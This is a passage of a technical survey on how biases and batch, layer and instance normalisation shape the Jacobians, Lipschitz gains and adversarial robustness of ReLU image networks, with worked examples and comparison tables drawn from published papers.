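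How much β(x) matters also depends on how the network was trained. Yu and Gao (2021), in *Robust and Information-theoretically Safe Bias Classifier against Adversarial Attacks*, classified MNIST digits with each part of a small convolutional network separately. After ordinary training, J(x)x alone classified 98.8% of the test images correctly and β(x) alone 15.6%. After training on adversarial examples, the figures were 90.6% and 98.8%. β(x) depends on the image only through the mask, so after adversarial training the mask alone was enough to identify almost every digit.

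Yu and Gao propose β(x) as a robust classifier because its gradient is zero wherever it exists. But this only stops attacks that follow β's own gradient. An attacker can still move the image into another linear region, for example by following the gradient of the whole network, as one of the attacks Yu and Gao test does.

### Including biases in a singular value analysis

Many definitions of sensitivity assume that scaling the input scales the output. Without a bias, a ReLU layer's behaviour on inputs of length 1 determines its behaviour everywhere. This is no longer true when the layer has a bias. For example, ReLU(x − 2) outputs zero for every input of length 1 or less, but has a slope of 1 above x = 2.

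Dittmer and colleagues considered three ways to extend their ReLU singular values to layers with biases. They rejected removing the bias, because it clearly influences the layer, and absorbing it into the weight matrix, because there is more than one way to do so. They instead used real data and kept the same bias in the original layer and its low-rank approximation. The resulting values describe the layer on the inputs it actually receives, but they depend on the chosen data.

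The usual way to absorb a bias is to append a constant 1 to the input and add the bias to the matrix as an extra column. For the example network's hidden layer, this gives [[1, 1, 0], [1, −1, 2]]. The largest singular value rises from 1.41 to 2.45, and the matching input direction, proportional to (1, −1, 2), lies mostly along the constant, which an attacker cannot change. Changing the constant to 2 and halving the extra column leaves the layer's function the same but reduces the largest singular value to 1.73. The singular values of the extended matrix therefore do not measure sensitivity to the image.

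Wan and Choe also extended the input, but to reproduce a network's values exactly. They joined all the biases of a trained network into one vector and treated it as a second part of the input. The value of any unit before its activation function is then the inner product of this extended input with a vector computed from the Jacobian. They checked the formula on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with three networks. In every layer tested, it gave a result within 1% of the true value for over 99.97% of the units, and they attribute the remaining errors to rounding. The method accounts for every bias, but the vector computed from the Jacobian still changes with the image because the masks do.

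### Networks without biases

Removing every bias from a ReLU network restores scaling but not superposition. Multiplying the input by a positive number α does not change the sign of any hidden value, so the mask and the Jacobian stay the same and f(αx) = αf(x). The linear regions become cones that start at the origin.

Image classifiers lose little accuracy without biases. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, trained three architectures on ImageNet with and without biases. Without them, the share of images whose correct class was among the five highest scores fell from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet, from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16 and from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50.

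They also compared the gradient at each image with its average along the straight line from the all-zero input to the image, after multiplying both by the input. The two differed by 79% to 98% on average with biases, but by at most 1.2% without them, which was numerical error. Biases therefore made the Jacobian vary greatly along this line, although the line is far longer than an adversarial perturbation.

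In *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) lowered the contrast of test images by multiplying them by a constant. At a tenth of the original contrast, the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 with biases fell from 75.4% to 47.3%. Without biases, it stayed at 73.8%. This invariance to scaling protects each image only along the line through the image and the origin, and an attacker can choose any other direction.

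Geng and colleagues also prove that if two images have the same mask and predicted class, every mixture of the two also has that class. This holds for any ReLU network, because linear regions are convex with or without biases, although the paper presents it as an advantage of removing biases.

In image denoisers, removing biases has a much larger effect. Mohan and colleagues trained four architectures with and without biases to remove random noise from photographs, using 400 images for training and 68 for testing. At the noise levels used in training, both versions worked well and β(x) was small. At higher noise levels, β(x) grew rapidly in the networks with biases and their performance collapsed. The networks without biases kept working even when the noise was more than ten times stronger than in training.

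The scaling property can explain only part of this. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the noise has a standard deviation of at most 10 in training but 90 in the test image. A network without biases gives exactly nine times the output it would give for a copy of the test image with every pixel value divided by nine. The noise in that copy is within the training range, but the picture is fainter than the training pictures. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the generalisation. Removing biases also did not help their networks handle new levels of blur.

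Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, measured the scaling property in a newer network and found relative errors below 0.0001. Adding a single layer normalisation raised the error to about 0.9. The bias-free network still removed noise at 3.1 times the highest training level, but Markou did not train a version with biases for comparison. Its Jacobian was far from symmetric, differing from its transpose by 0.93 times its own size. Removing biases therefore does not guarantee a symmetric Jacobian, although Mohan and colleagues had found nearly symmetric ones in their denoisers.

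A network without biases must put an input and all its positive multiples in the same class. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) argues that this rarely matters in practice, because no two images in a normalised dataset are multiples of each other. Pixels with the same non-zero value in every image can also act as a bias.

*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) studies a problem where biases do matter. The data lie on two spheres with the same centre, and a point's class depends only on which sphere it is on. Without biases, moving a point directly outward or inward to the other sphere multiplies its score by a positive number, so the predicted class does not change when it should. The paper shows that a large enough bias on the output corrects this error. Photographs are different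 because lowering their contrast does not usually change what they show.

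## Batch normalisation as a map: affine when frozen, non-linear when it uses the batch

Batch normalisation adds a constant to each channel, as a bias does, but it also multiplies the channel by a number. It therefore changes gains as well as masks. For a value z in one channel, the layer computes

y = γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are a mean and a variance for the channel, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and ε is a small constant, typically 0.00001, that prevents division by zero.

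The layer has two modes, which differ only in where μ and σ² come from. During training, it computes them from the current batch, using every image and every position in the channel, so they depend on the input and the layer is non-linear. At test time, it normally uses running averages stored during training. These frozen statistics are fixed numbers, so the layer is affine.

### Folding the layer into the convolution

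With frozen statistics, let s = γ/√(σ² + ε). If a convolution with weights w and bias b produces z, the two layers together compute

s(w·x + b − μ) + β = (sw)·x + s(b − μ) + β.

This is a single convolution with weights sw and bias s(b − μ) + β. Replacing the two layers with this one is called folding. For example, take the filter (−1, 2, −1) without a bias, and let μ = 2, σ² = 0.25, γ = 1 and β = 0.5. Ignoring ε, s is 2, so the folded filter is (−2, 4, −2) and its bias is −3.5.

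Some residual networks normalise the sum of a shortcut and a branch, but also pass the same sum unnormalised along the next shortcut, so no single convolution can absorb the batch normalisation layer. The layer is still affine, and an analyst can include it as a diagonal matrix and a constant.

Proposition 4 of Tsuzuku and Sato relies on the same fact. Their proof represents a normalisation layer at test time as a diagonal matrix with equal entries within each channel. This matrix applies the scaling by s but omits the shift, which is valid in a linear network because constants do not affect its response to a perturbation. The proposition matters for their experiments because all four of their ImageNet classifiers contained batch normalisation, which they had added after every convolution of VGG16 and GoogLeNet to speed up training.

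Folding batch normalisation into the convolution keeps the Fourier structure because each channel's scale is the same at every position. At frequency (u, v), folding replaces the channel-mixing matrix P(u,v) with S·P(u,v), where S is the diagonal matrix of channel scales. With wrap-around padding and stride 1, the singular directions can still be single waves combined with channel weights, but the gains change.

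Suppose a one-dimensional layer has one input channel and two output channels, with the filters (−1, 2, −1) and (1, 2, 1). The table gives the layer's gains on four pixels for three choices of channel scales.

| Channel scales | Constant wave | One cycle | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 4 |
| (2, 0.5) | 2 | 4.12 | 8 |
| (0.5, 2) | 8 | 4.12 | 2 |

The normalisation determines whether the two filters are most sensitive to the alternating wave or the constant wave. With several input channels, the scales also affect how the most sensitive direction divides a wave among those channels. If all the scales are equal, the singular directions stay the same.

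### Scales and shifts in the example network

Suppose frozen normalisation multiplies the second hidden channel of the example network by 5, as it does with γ = 1 and σ² = 0.04, and adds no shift. The first layer's matrix becomes [[1, 1], [5, −5]]. The global linear model changes from [0, 2] to

[1 − 5, 1 + 5] = [−4, 6].

Its largest gain rises from 2 to 7.21, and its singular direction turns 34 degrees away from the x2 axis. With both units on, raising x1 by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.4, whereas an analysis of the original weights predicts that x1 has no effect.

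| Input | Mask | Jacobian without normalisation | Jacobian with the second channel scaled by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (−4, 6) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −2) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−5, 5) |
| (−2, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The masks stay the same because the scale is positive. In a deeper network, the masks of later layers can change because those layers add the channels in new proportions. A negative γ reverses the channel's sign and can change the mask immediately.

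The shift can change the mask, just as a bias can. If the stored mean of the second channel is −2, the layer computes 5(z + 2). At the input (1, 2), this switches the second unit on and changes the Jacobian from (1, 1) to (−4, 6). Tsuzuku and Sato's scaling matrix cannot account for this change.

The learned parameters also determine roughly how many units are on, and so how much of a faint wave the ReLU passes. Over the training data, a normalised channel has mean β and standard deviation |γ|. If its values follow a bell curve, half of its units are on when β = 0, and 84% are on when β = |γ|.

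### Why the convolution's singular values are not enough

Halving all the weights of a convolution halves its output, and with it the batch's mean and standard deviation. The normalised output stays the same, apart from the tiny effect of ε. This also holds at test time once the stored statistics have been updated. Halving the weights in each of 20 normalised layers therefore divides the product of the convolutions' largest singular values by about a million, but does not change how the network responds to any perturbation.

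The convolutions' singular values alone thus give no valid limit on the network's gain, and neither do the normalisation scales alone. Only the folded layer, which combines the two, has a meaningful gain. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, report that γ/σ was above 1 in a wide range of trained models, but caution that its absolute value partly reflects the arbitrary size of the weights.

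*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* states that limiting the singular values of the convolutional and dense layers effectively controls the Lipschitz constant of architectures such as ResNet-18, because the other components, such as ReLU and max-pooling, have a Lipschitz constant of 1. This reasoning leaves out normalisation layers, so it suits the ResNet-18 models without batch normalisation that the thesis uses in the accompanying experiment. The standard ResNet-18 does have normalisation layers, and the Lipschitz constant of each is the largest |γ|/√(σ² + ε) among its channels, which can be far above 1.

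### Normalisation compensates when the convolution is clipped

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested a defence that clips a convolution, lowering any singular value above a limit to that limit, as Sedghi and colleagues did. They trained a small MNIST network with one convolutional and one dense layer at a series of decreasing limits. As the limit fell, the largest singular value of the batch normalisation layer rose, while that of the convolution and normalisation together fell only slightly.

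They found the same problem in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They had clipped the gain of every convolution to 1, but some convolutions still had a much larger gain when combined with the normalisation layer that followed.

Much of this compensation occurs because batch normalisation is insensitive to the scale of the weights. If clipping shrank all singular values by the same factor, σ would shrink by that factor too, and the normalisation would cancel the change exactly. But clipping lowers only the largest singular values, so it also changes the ratios between them, which is consistent with the slight fall in the combined gain. Training can also adjust γ.

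Earlier defences limited the normalisation layer separately, by reducing |γ| wherever |γ|/√(σ² + ε) was too large. The product bound for the convolution and normalisation together can again be much too high. For example, suppose a convolution has gains of 4 and 0.5 in two channels, and normalisation multiplies these channels by 0.25 and 2. The combined gain is 1 in both channels, but the separate bounds multiply to 4 · 2 = 8. Clipping each layer to 1 would needlessly reduce the combined gains to 0.25 and 0.5.

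Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues instead clip the combination. Their method only needs to evaluate an affine function f(x) = Mx + c. Subtracting f(0) removes the constant, and the gradient of

½‖f(x) − f(0)‖²

with respect to x is MᵀMx. Repeating this step is a version of the power method that LinearScope uses, and it finds the top singular direction v1 without storing M. The method then changes the convolution's weights until the output change for v1 has the required length. Because f can be any chain of affine layers, it can include the normalisation layer, as long as the statistics stay fixed during the calculation.

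With this method, the combined gains in three layers of a ResNet-18 moved towards the target of 1, even though the normalisation layers' own gains could rise to about ten times the target. The table compares test accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images for ResNet-18 and DLA, a larger classifier, with all convolutions clipped to 1.

| Treatment of normalisation | ResNet-18 | DLA |
|---|---|---|
| Not limited | 95.3% | 95.5% |
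| Clipped separately | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| Clipped together with the convolution | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Removed | 92.1% | Did not train |

Separate clipping reduced accuracy by about five percentage points, but clipping the combination reduced it by less than one. The separate limits therefore restricted the networks far more than was necessary to meet the target for the combined gain.

### The Jacobian with batch statistics

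In batch mode, let z1, …, zm be all the values in one channel across the batch, and let ẑi = (zi − μ)/σ, ignoring ε. Raising zj by a small amount t raises the mean by t/m and the standard deviation by tẑj/m. Differentiating yi = γẑi + β therefore gives

∂yi/∂zj = (γ/σ)(δij − 1/m − ẑiẑj/m),

where δij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The first term is the whole Jacobian when the statistics are frozen. The second term comes from the change in the mean, and the third from the change in the standard deviation.

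A batch with the values (0, 0, 4, 4) has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so its normalised values are (−1, −1, 1, 1). With γ = 1 and frozen statistics, raising the first value by 0.1 raises its output by 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged. With batch statistics, the same change raises the first output by about 0.025 and lowers the second by about 0.025. The other two barely change, because the effects of the mean and the standard deviation cancel for them.

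The derivation is not new. *A theoretical framework for deep locally connected ReLU network* (2018) already describes the backward pass of batch normalisation as a projection, and *Beyond BatchNorm* (2021) splits it into two projections applied one after the other. Doan and colleagues write the Jacobian without γ as P/σ, with

P = I − 11ᵀ/m − ẑẑᵀ/m,

where 1 is the vector of ones. The entries of ẑ sum to zero and their squares sum to m, so P removes two parts of any small change: the part that moves all values equally and the part proportional to ẑ. The layer cancels both, because moving all values equally or stretching them around their mean leaves the normalised values the same. P leaves every other change intact. The gain in a given batch can therefore never exceed |γ|/σ, the gain with the same statistics frozen.

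When batch normalisation uses the batch's statistics, the map is not linear or affine, since doubling every value in the batch leaves the output unchanged. In the extreme case of a channel with only two values, the layer turns any two different values into −1 and 1, so small changes have no effect unless they swap the order of the values.

Batch mode also makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in the batch. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) notes that the Jacobian of a normalisation layer after a convolution links all images and positions in a channel. Different channels do not affect each other, so its method stores only one block of the Jacobian per channel to save memory. For 32 images and 64 channels of 56 by 56 positions, this reduces the number of entries from about 41 trillion to 640 billion.

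The extra terms shrink as the batch grows. A value's effect on its own output is (γ/σ)(1 − (1 + ẑi²)/m). With m = 256, this is 99.6% of the frozen gain for a value at the mean and 90% for a value five standard deviations away. Doan and colleagues therefore treat the model with fixed statistics as the large-batch limit.

In a convolutional layer, m is the number of images times the number of positions. A single position therefore has almost no effect on the statistics, but an adversarial perturbation changes many positions at once. Adding the same amount to every position of one image in a batch of 32 moves the mean by 1/32 of that amount. A striped wave that averages to zero does not move the mean, and to first order it changes the standard deviation only if it matches a pattern already present in the image. For faint stripes in a large batch, the frozen Jacobian is therefore a good approximation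 for a single layer, provided it uses that batch's σ.

Small differences between batches can still grow over many layers. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which two batches of 64 points passed through a linear network with batch normalisation. The batches shared 63 points, which formed a circle, and differed in the remaining one. Within each batch, the network acted as an affine map and turned the circle into an ellipse. But the map's coefficients depended on the whole batch, and the two sets of outputs quickly became uncorrelated as depth increased.

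### Exponential growth with orthogonal weights

In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove that the Lipschitz constant of a network in batch mode can grow exponentially with depth, even when no weight matrix can lengthen a perturbation. Their basic network has no activation functions, biases or mean subtraction. Its input is a square matrix X with one row per example and one column per channel. Each layer multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix, which mixes the channels without changing the overall length, and then divides each column by its length.

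According to their Theorem 2.3, for every depth L there are orthogonal weights that give the network a Lipschitz constant of at least

C·exp(cL),

where C and c are positive numbers that do not depend on L. All the singular values of an orthogonal matrix are 1, so the product bound computed from the weights alone would be 1 at every depth.

A version with two examples and two channels shows how this works. Let the columns a and b have length 1 and be separated by a small angle ψ. Every layer forms 0.87a + 0.5b and −0.5a + 0.87b, a rotation by 30 degrees, and rescales both columns to length 1. A short calculation shows that the new angle ψ′ satisfies

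tan ψ′ = 2 tan ψ.

If tan ψ starts at 1/1,024, the columns are 45 degrees apart after ten layers, whereas identical columns stay identical. The two batches can therefore start only 0.0007 apart and end at least 0.54 apart, a gain of at least 780. With 20 layers and a correspondingly smaller starting angle, the gain is at least 800,000. No layer divides these columns by less than 0.36, so the growth comes from many moderate steps rather than one division by almost zero.

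The general proof uses the same separation by rank, the number of linearly independent columns. Mixing and rescaling columns cannot raise the rank, so a matrix with dependent columns still has dependent columns after every layer. A matrix very close to it may have independent columns that point in almost the same direction, and the layers can gradually spread these apart.

Soleymani and colleagues measure the spread with det(XᵀX)^(1/k), where X has k columns of length 1. This number is 0 if the columns are linearly dependent and 1 if they are perpendicular. Meterez and colleagues had already proved that a random rotation followed by normalisation raises it on average. While it is below a chosen limit under 1, at least one rotation multiplies it by a fixed factor greater than 1. The proof uses such a rotation at each layer.

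After L layers, an input that began exponentially close to a matrix with dependent columns has well-spread columns. The output's distance from any matrix with dependent columns is at least its smallest singular value, which the proof bounds from below by a constant. Since the starting distance shrinks exponentially with L, the ratio of the final distance to the starting distance grows exponentially. Adding a linear classifier with its boundary halfway between the two outputs produces an adversarial example, because an exponentially small perturbation changes the original input's class even though its score does not shrink with depth.

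The theorem does not cover frozen statistics, because its layers divide by the column lengths of the current batch. If the lengths are frozen, the whole network becomes one matrix, and its gain depends on the stored values. Stored lengths of 1 or more limit the gain to 1 at any depth. If the stored lengths come from the batch with identical columns, each layer of the two-channel network becomes a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 2, and ten layers have a gain of at least 1,024. The gain can therefore grow exponentially with frozen statistics too, but in that case an analyst can detect the growth by computing the singular values of the folded network.

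The result also concerns the worst case. In Soleymani and colleagues' two-channel simulation, the distance between constructed pairs of inputs grew exponentially, but for random pairs of nearby inputs, the median and 95th percentile of the gain stayed nearly flat. The constructed pairs differ across the whole batch, whereas an attacker may control only one image in it. The weights were chosen to produce the growth, not learned from data.

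The proof extends to layers that subtract the mean, by using inputs whose columns already average to zero. It also extends to ReLU networks, by adding a shift of 2 to every channel. The normalised values in this construction lie between −1 and 1, so the shift keeps every unit on and the ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged. The growth can therefore still occur in networks with ReLUs, but the proof does not cover networks in which the mask changes.

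### Average growth in random networks

Yang and colleagues studied typical rather than worst-case behaviour. Their theory describes very wide, fully connected networks with random weights and no skip connections. In batch mode, the squared length of the gradient grows by a constant factor at each layer it passes through. Without activation functions, this factor is

(B − 2)/(B − 3)

for a batch of B examples. With B = 128, the gradient becomes only about 22% longer over 50 layers. With ReLU, the factor falls as the batch grows, but never below π/(π − 1), or about 1.467. Over 50 layers, the gradient becomes at least 14,000 times longer. This contradicts a conjecture in the original 2015 paper on batch normalisation, that the method might keep the singular values of each layer's Jacobian close to 1.

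The growth without activation functions disappears for large batches, but the ReLU growth remains, and frozen statistics do not remove it. Yang and colleagues show that, deep in such a network, the ReLU outputs have a mean square of 1/2 and the outputs for two different inputs have a cosine similarity of about 1/π. A share of 1/π of the next layer's mean square is therefore common to all inputs, and only

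½(1 − 1/π) ≈ 0.34

varies between them. Normalisation subtracts the common part and scales the remaining variance up to 1, which multiplies squared gradients by about 2.93. The ReLU mask then halves them, giving 1.467. This calculation treats the mean and variance as fixed numbers, so it also applies to frozen statistics that match the data.

The theory covers networks before training. Yang and colleagues observed that a single training step made the gradients much more even across layers. Skip connections also slow the growth, as De and Smith (2020) show in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*. In their random residual networks without normalisation, the variance of the hidden values doubles at every block. A branch that normalises its input adds a variance of only about 1, so the input to block ℓ has a variance of about ℓ, and the normalisation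 in that block divides by about √ℓ.

The branch therefore contributes less and less relative to the shortcut. By the same reasoning, the squared length of a small perturbation grows by a factor of about 1 + 1/ℓ at block ℓ. Over 50 blocks these factors multiply to 51, so the perturbation becomes about seven times longer instead of thousands of times. De and Smith measured variances in a convolutional residual network, which rose in proportion to depth, as predicted. They also trained a 1,000-layer network without normalisation by multiplying each branch by 1/√d at the start of training, where d is the number of blocks. This network reached 94.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% for the version with batch normalisation.

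### Layer and instance normalisation

Layer normalisation and instance normalisation use the same formula as batch normalisation but compute the mean and variance from a single image, both in training and at test time. Instance normalisation computes them separately for each channel, while layer normalisation computes them across all channels. An image's output therefore doesn't depend on other images, but the statistics are not frozen, so neither layer can be folded into a convolution.

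The batch-mode Jacobian applies to both, with m counting the values within one image. The extra terms can be much larger than in a batch. On a 7-by-7 map, instance normalisation uses only 49 values per channel, so a value two standard deviations from the mean has about 90% of the gain it would have with fixed statistics. The layer removes any constant added to the whole map, and any small change in contrast, meaning a change proportional to each value's deviation from the mean.

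The factor γ/σ also changes from image to image. Halving the contrast of a feature map halves σ and doubles the gain for a faint perturbation of fixed size. Batch normalisation with frozen statistics has the same gain for both versions. To reduce a network with layer or instance normalisation to a single matrix for all images, an analyst would therefore have to remove the activation functions and also fix the mean and variance at values that are correct for only some images.

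## Does batch normalisation make networks easier to fool?

In most experiments, networks trained with batch normalisation classify clean images slightly better and attacked images considerably worse than networks trained without it. But normalisation layers with frozen statistics fold into the convolutions, so a network trained without normalisation could in principle have ended up with the same weights. The extra vulnerability must therefore come from the weights and constants that training with batch normalisation produces. Researchers disagree about how this training makes networks more vulnerable.

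### Accuracy with and without normalisation

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared convolutional networks with and without batch normalisation. Their main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and moves the image back whenever it leaves the allowed distance. They used 20 steps and let each input value change by at most 0.03, or 0.01 for ImageNet. SVHN, in the first row of the table, contains photographs of house numbers. For ImageNet, an answer counted as correct if the right class had one of the five highest scores.

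| Network and data | Clean, without | Clean, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 90.4% | 91.5% | 32.8% | 22.0% |

The paper's abstract reports double-digit losses on five datasets, but some losses were smaller. The wide residual network lost about five percentage points. Four ImageNet networks lost 8.5 to 11 points in top-five accuracy, but only 2.4 to 4.2 points in top-one accuracy.

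The size of the gap also depends on the strength of the attack. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, attacked VGG16 on ImageNet in two ways. With perturbations of length at most 0.25, accuracy was 15.6% without normalisation and 6.0% with it. When each value could change by up to 1/255, the figures were 1.8% and 0.6%. The second attack can move an image about six times as far, so it reduced both networks to near-zero accuracy, where the gap could only be small.

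Misleading gradients, which can also make a network look robust by sending the attack in the wrong direction, probably don't explain the results. Benz and colleagues repeated the length-limited test with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a different objective, and got 16.7% and 6.8%. Galloway and colleagues also attacked the ImageNet networks with perturbations computed on other networks, and the results agreed with those of the direct attacks.

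Differences in training are a more serious objection, because batch normalisation allows higher learning rates. However, both VGG8 comparisons in the table used the same learning rate with and without the layer. Galloway and colleagues then trained for longer and gave the normalised networks a ten times higher initial rate. With 8 layers, accuracy under attack was 55.6% without normalisation and 40.6% with it. With 13 layers, it was 40.3% without and 28.5% with. Going from 8 to 13 layers without normalisation lowered accuracy about as much as adding normalisation to the 8-layer network. They could not compare deeper networks, because plain VGG networks with more than 13 layers did not train without normalisation.

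The results for random noise are less consistent. Under Gaussian noise, batch normalisation lowered a 13-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.5% to 43.6%. On ImageNet, it raised VGG16's accuracy under noise from 60.7% to 65.4%.

Later work has confirmed the effect, though its cause is less settled. The 2025 thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* reports a large gap under PGD, and Soleymani and colleagues found in 2026 that noise often reduced accuracy more sharply in normalised networks. They also cite *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022), by Haotao Wang and colleagues, and *BatchNorm Layers Have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), by Zeise and Vlaar, as evidence of a large effect.

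### Four explanations and their predictions

The explanations below do not exclude one another, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Normalisation raises the network's gain | Limiting the combined gain of convolution and normalisation should restore robustness |
| Stored statistics do not fit attacked images | Statistics from the attacked batch should restore robustness, and layers that store no statistics should be safe |
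| Normalisation helps the network learn fragile features | Networks should find fragile features harder to learn without normalisation |
| Normalisation amplifies perturbations that raise the rank of the input | Such perturbations should do more harm than others of equal energy, especially in normalised networks |

### Larger gains

A high gain alone does not make a classifier easy to fool, because multiplying all its scores by ten raises the gain tenfold without changing any prediction. Normalisation makes a network easier to fool only if it raises the gain by a larger factor than it raises the margin between the correct class and the others.

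The best evidence comes from *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, which compares versions of ResNet-18 under PGD attacks, with and without every convolutional and dense layer clipped to 1.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised, not clipped | 15.3% | 22.2% |
| Normalised, clipped | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Not normalised, clipped | 78.5% | 41.4% |

On CIFAR-10, clipping hardly helped while the normalisation layers were present. This fits the earlier finding that normalisation restores much of the gain that clipping removes. But the comparison did not include an unclipped network without normalisation, so it does not show how much of the final improvement depends on limiting the gain.

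A more direct test of the explanation is to keep the normalisation and clip it together with the convolution. According to the thesis, this can make a network more robust without lowering its accuracy, as the explanation predicts.

One result from Galloway and colleagues fits this explanation less well. When they trained fully connected networks with up to about 25 layers on MNIST, larger batches made the normalised networks less robust. In Yang and colleagues' theory of untrained ReLU networks, gradients grow more slowly with depth when the batch is larger, which might suggest the opposite. The result is weak evidence against the explanation, because the learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size and the theory does not describe trained networks.

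### Stored statistics that do not fit attacked images

Batch normalisation stores means and variances computed from clean training images. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, proposed that an attack shifts the hidden values away from these statistics, so the layer subtracts the wrong mean and divides by the wrong standard deviation. To test this, they replaced the stored statistics with those of the attacked test batch, without retraining the network.

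| Data | Clean, stored | Clean, batch | PGD, stored | PGD, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 7.7% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 87.2% | 23.1% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 63.5% | 4.4% | 19.0% |

A similar CIFAR-10 network without normalisation reached 29.0% under PGD. Awais and colleagues concluded that the extra vulnerability disappears with batch statistics.

Part of this improvement occurs because a layer using batch statistics cancels any shift that is the same for all the values in a channel, whereas a layer using stored statistics passes the shift on.

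This protection works only if the attack shifts many images in the batch in the same way. Awais and colleagues used batches of 128 images. If an attacker changes only one of them, the batch mean hardly moves, and the layer passes on almost all of the change. Accuracy collapsed with small test batches.

The comparison also has to use attacks computed through the batch statistics. A perturbation designed for the stored statistics targets a slightly different function, so it may fail more often for that reason alone.

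*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) fills each test batch with patches of a single image, so the batch statistics don't depend on other people's images. But it uses those statistics to detect unusual images, not to resist attacks.

Instance, layer and group normalisation provide a better test because they never store statistics. Group normalisation pools several channels of an image at a time. The table shows the accuracy that Benz and colleagues measured under PGD with perturbations of length at most 0.25.

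| Network and data | None | Batch | Instance | Layer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 34.0% | 28.6% | 13.4% | 28.9% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 29.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 30.4% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 17.4% | 20.3% |

Every type of normalisation made every network less robust, so stored statistics cannot be the main cause. Awais and colleagues had found that layer normalisation improved accuracy under PGD, to 30.1% from 29.0% with no normalisation. But their unnormalised network was poorly trained, classifying only 82.9% of clean images correctly, against 89.4% with layer normalisation. The unnormalised CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 in the table was more accurate on clean images than the normalised one, at 92.2% against 90.4%.

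### Fragile features

Benz and colleagues instead argue that normalisation changes what a network learns. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image. With the two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each image. For example, a feature with an average of 1 and one with an average of 0.1 both help to classify clean images, but if an attack can lower y·f(x) by 0.2, the first is robust and the second is fragile.

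The most direct evidence comes from experiments with training sets in which either mainly robust or mainly fragile features predict the label. Networks without batch normalisation had difficulty learning the fragile features. When robust and fragile features predicted conflicting labels, networks learned the robust ones first and partly forgot them later in training. Batch normalisation could therefore raise clean accuracy and lower robustness by helping a network learn the fragile features, which are learned later.

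Instance normalisation complicates this account because it made a network less robust without making it more accurate. It lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 66.5% to 63.1% and its accuracy under attack from 30.4% to 14.3%. Benz and colleagues suggest that instance normalisation removes a robust feature by discarding the style of an image, such as its colours.

They also found that normalised networks coped worse with noise but better with fog and changes in contrast. They take this as a sign that these networks use fragile features, because they expect noise to damage mainly the fragile features and fog and contrast mainly the robust ones. Networks with instance normalisation coped best with changes in contrast, but a simpler explanation for this is that the layer cancels such changes in each channel, whatever the network has learned.

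To measure the robustness of features separately from their usefulness, Benz and colleagues compared the gradient g of the loss at an image with the gradient g′ at a slightly altered copy:

g·g′ / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖).

This cosine similarity is 1 if the gradients have the same direction. It fell during ordinary training and was lower throughout with batch normalisation. Under adversarial training it stayed close to 1, and normalisation made little difference.

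However, the similarity measures how linear the loss is near an image, not how fragile the features are. A two-class logistic classifier scores 1 whatever its weights, because all its gradients for a given class have the same direction. A small perturbation may still fool it. The result does show that the gradient at one image is a poorer guide to the loss nearby in a normalised network.

The two explanations, fragile features and larger gains, may describe the same change, because a network that relies on a fragile feature must respond strongly to small changes in it, relative to the network's margin. One could separate the explanations by limiting the combined gain of normalised layers and testing whether the network still learns fragile features.

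### Rank separation

Soleymani and colleagues derive their explanation from their theorem on exponential growth. The theorem concerns perturbations that raise the rank of a matrix representing a whole batch, but in the experiments the matrix is a single image, with its pixels in rows and columns.

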